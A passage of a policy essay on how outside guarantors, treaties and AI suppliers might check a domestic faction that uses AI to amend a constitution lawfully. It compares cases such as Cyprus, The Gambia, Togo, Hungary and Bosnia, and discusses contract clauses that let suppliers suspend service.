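An outside guarantee of a constitution works only if the guarantor notices the breach in time, is willing to act and is stronger than the faction. If several states share the guarantee, enough of them must agree to act.

| Case | Was the breach obvious? | Did the guarantors agree to act? | Were they stronger? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American South, 1867 | Yes | Yes | Yes | New governments, until support faded |
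| Cyprus, 1974 | Yes | No | Turkey was | The coup failed and the island split |
| The Gambia, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The election winner took office |
| Togo, 2024 | No, parliament had voted | No | Probably | The new constitution stayed |
| Hungary, 2010–2026 | Only gradually | On money, late | Partly | Voters removed the government |
| Bosnia, 2026 | Only gradually | No | Yes | Unresolved |

A faction that wins its 134 votes lawfully would look more like Togo's government than like Jammeh. Guarantors agree most easily about a stolen election or a coup, and the faction needs neither. Even if the guarantors understood exactly what its amendments would do, they would still have to convince one another that a lawful vote called for a response.

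If the guarantors need unanimity to act, the faction could use its AI to win over whichever government is easiest to persuade, perhaps by offering it a gas contract or a vote on another issue. This is ordinary diplomacy, and Hungary and Poland did this without AI.

### Small states and leading states

AI's largest effect could be on the relative strength of outside powers and the domestic faction, though no case yet shows how. A party in a small country might have a decisive advantage over its domestic opponents while renting all its AI from an American company. The US government could then cut the party off far more easily than the opposition could defeat it, and might be able to protect the country's constitution without sending troops.

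That dependence would also let the guarantor exploit the country. It could demand a military base or cheap minerals in return for protection, or side with the faction. With much better AI than anyone in the country, it might even assemble a two-thirds majority there for its own amendment. A guarantor strong enough to defeat a faction may also be able to keep its troops in the country against the government's wishes, as Turkey has in Cyprus.

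No outside power is stronger than the states that lead in AI. Forethought warns that a coup in the leading country, which it takes to be the United States and possibly China in future, could let the plotters effectively seize control of the rest of the world. A faction that captured such a state by constitutional amendment might be able to do the same.

Other countries would have some leverage as long as AI depended on their factories. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces most of those chips. An embargo might slow the faction, but it wouldn't switch off chips already in its data centres, and the United States has a great deal of leverage over both the Netherlands and Taiwan. Other countries would have to apply this pressure early.

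### Who asked them to intervene?

Many people object that a nation's constitution is its own business. In October, Republika Srpska's government wrote to the Security Council that the Peace Implementation Council has no legal authority at all (Madžarević, 2026, *Lobiranje nije promijenilo izvještaj OHR-a*). The same letter complained that Bosnia's Constitutional Court had only seven judges, although Republika Srpska's own authorities had refused to fill the vacancies. Even Wolfgang Petritsch, a former High Representative, questions the Office of the High Representative, according to Ferstl. Bosnian parties disagree about whether to abolish the office, keep it or move it to Brussels (Katić, *Ukidanje, selidba ili podrška?*).

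One reply is that a country can consent to outside protection in advance. Uitz recalls that 84 percent of voters in Hungary's 2003 referendum approved joining the EU, and Hungary may leave if it wishes. Bosnians, by contrast, never voted on the peace agreement that created the High Representative. But a faction that controls the government could use the right to leave to escape outside constraints. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, all under military rule, left ECOWAS in January 2025. A long notice period would help by delaying the exit, and the EU's is two years unless both sides agree otherwise.

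It also matters whether the guarantor enforces decisions made at home or makes its own. ECOWAS enforced a choice Gambian voters had already made, while Schmidt wrote rules for Bosnians himself. A treaty could limit guarantors to enforcing election results and court rulings, require several of them to approve any action, and end the arrangement after a fixed time. These limits would make it harder for a guarantor to take control itself, but would also slow its response. Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, wants Bosnia's guarantors to use their powers one last time to make the office unnecessary, according to Sarajevo Times' *Bosnia and Herzegovina before the UN Security Council on October 30* (2026).

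### Companies that can withhold service

An AI company could check a foreign government by contract. Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into their terms of service for government customers, and to enforce those rules technically so that a head of state acting alone can't remove them. For example, a contract could let the supplier suspend AI systems used for policing and surveillance, but not those used by hospitals, if the government cancelled an election or ignored a final court ruling. Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several providers.

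In September 2025, Microsoft similarly cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but it acted only after journalists exposed the practice, and the unit reportedly moved the data elsewhere within days. A faction could prepare for such a cutoff by keeping an open-weight model and its own chips, or by signing with a second supplier that scrutinized its customers less.

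Suppliers also have to notice a breach and agree to act, and they often have an interest in not acting. A large government contract is hard to give up. A supplier's home government might forbid it to withdraw, or order it to withdraw from a country whose constitution was in no danger. The supplier might itself be part of the faction.

A supplier's consent is therefore a poor substitute for a public guarantee. Treaties set out guarantors' duties, and other states and voters can criticise guarantors for failing to meet them, as people have criticised Britain over Cyprus for fifty years. A company can usually rewrite its terms, sell itself or stop offering a product without asking the citizens who depend on it. A company that can switch off a tyrant's police software can also use that power to threaten a legislature before a vote. A safer contract would name the events that allow suspension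 and let an international court or another outside body decide whether one had occurred.
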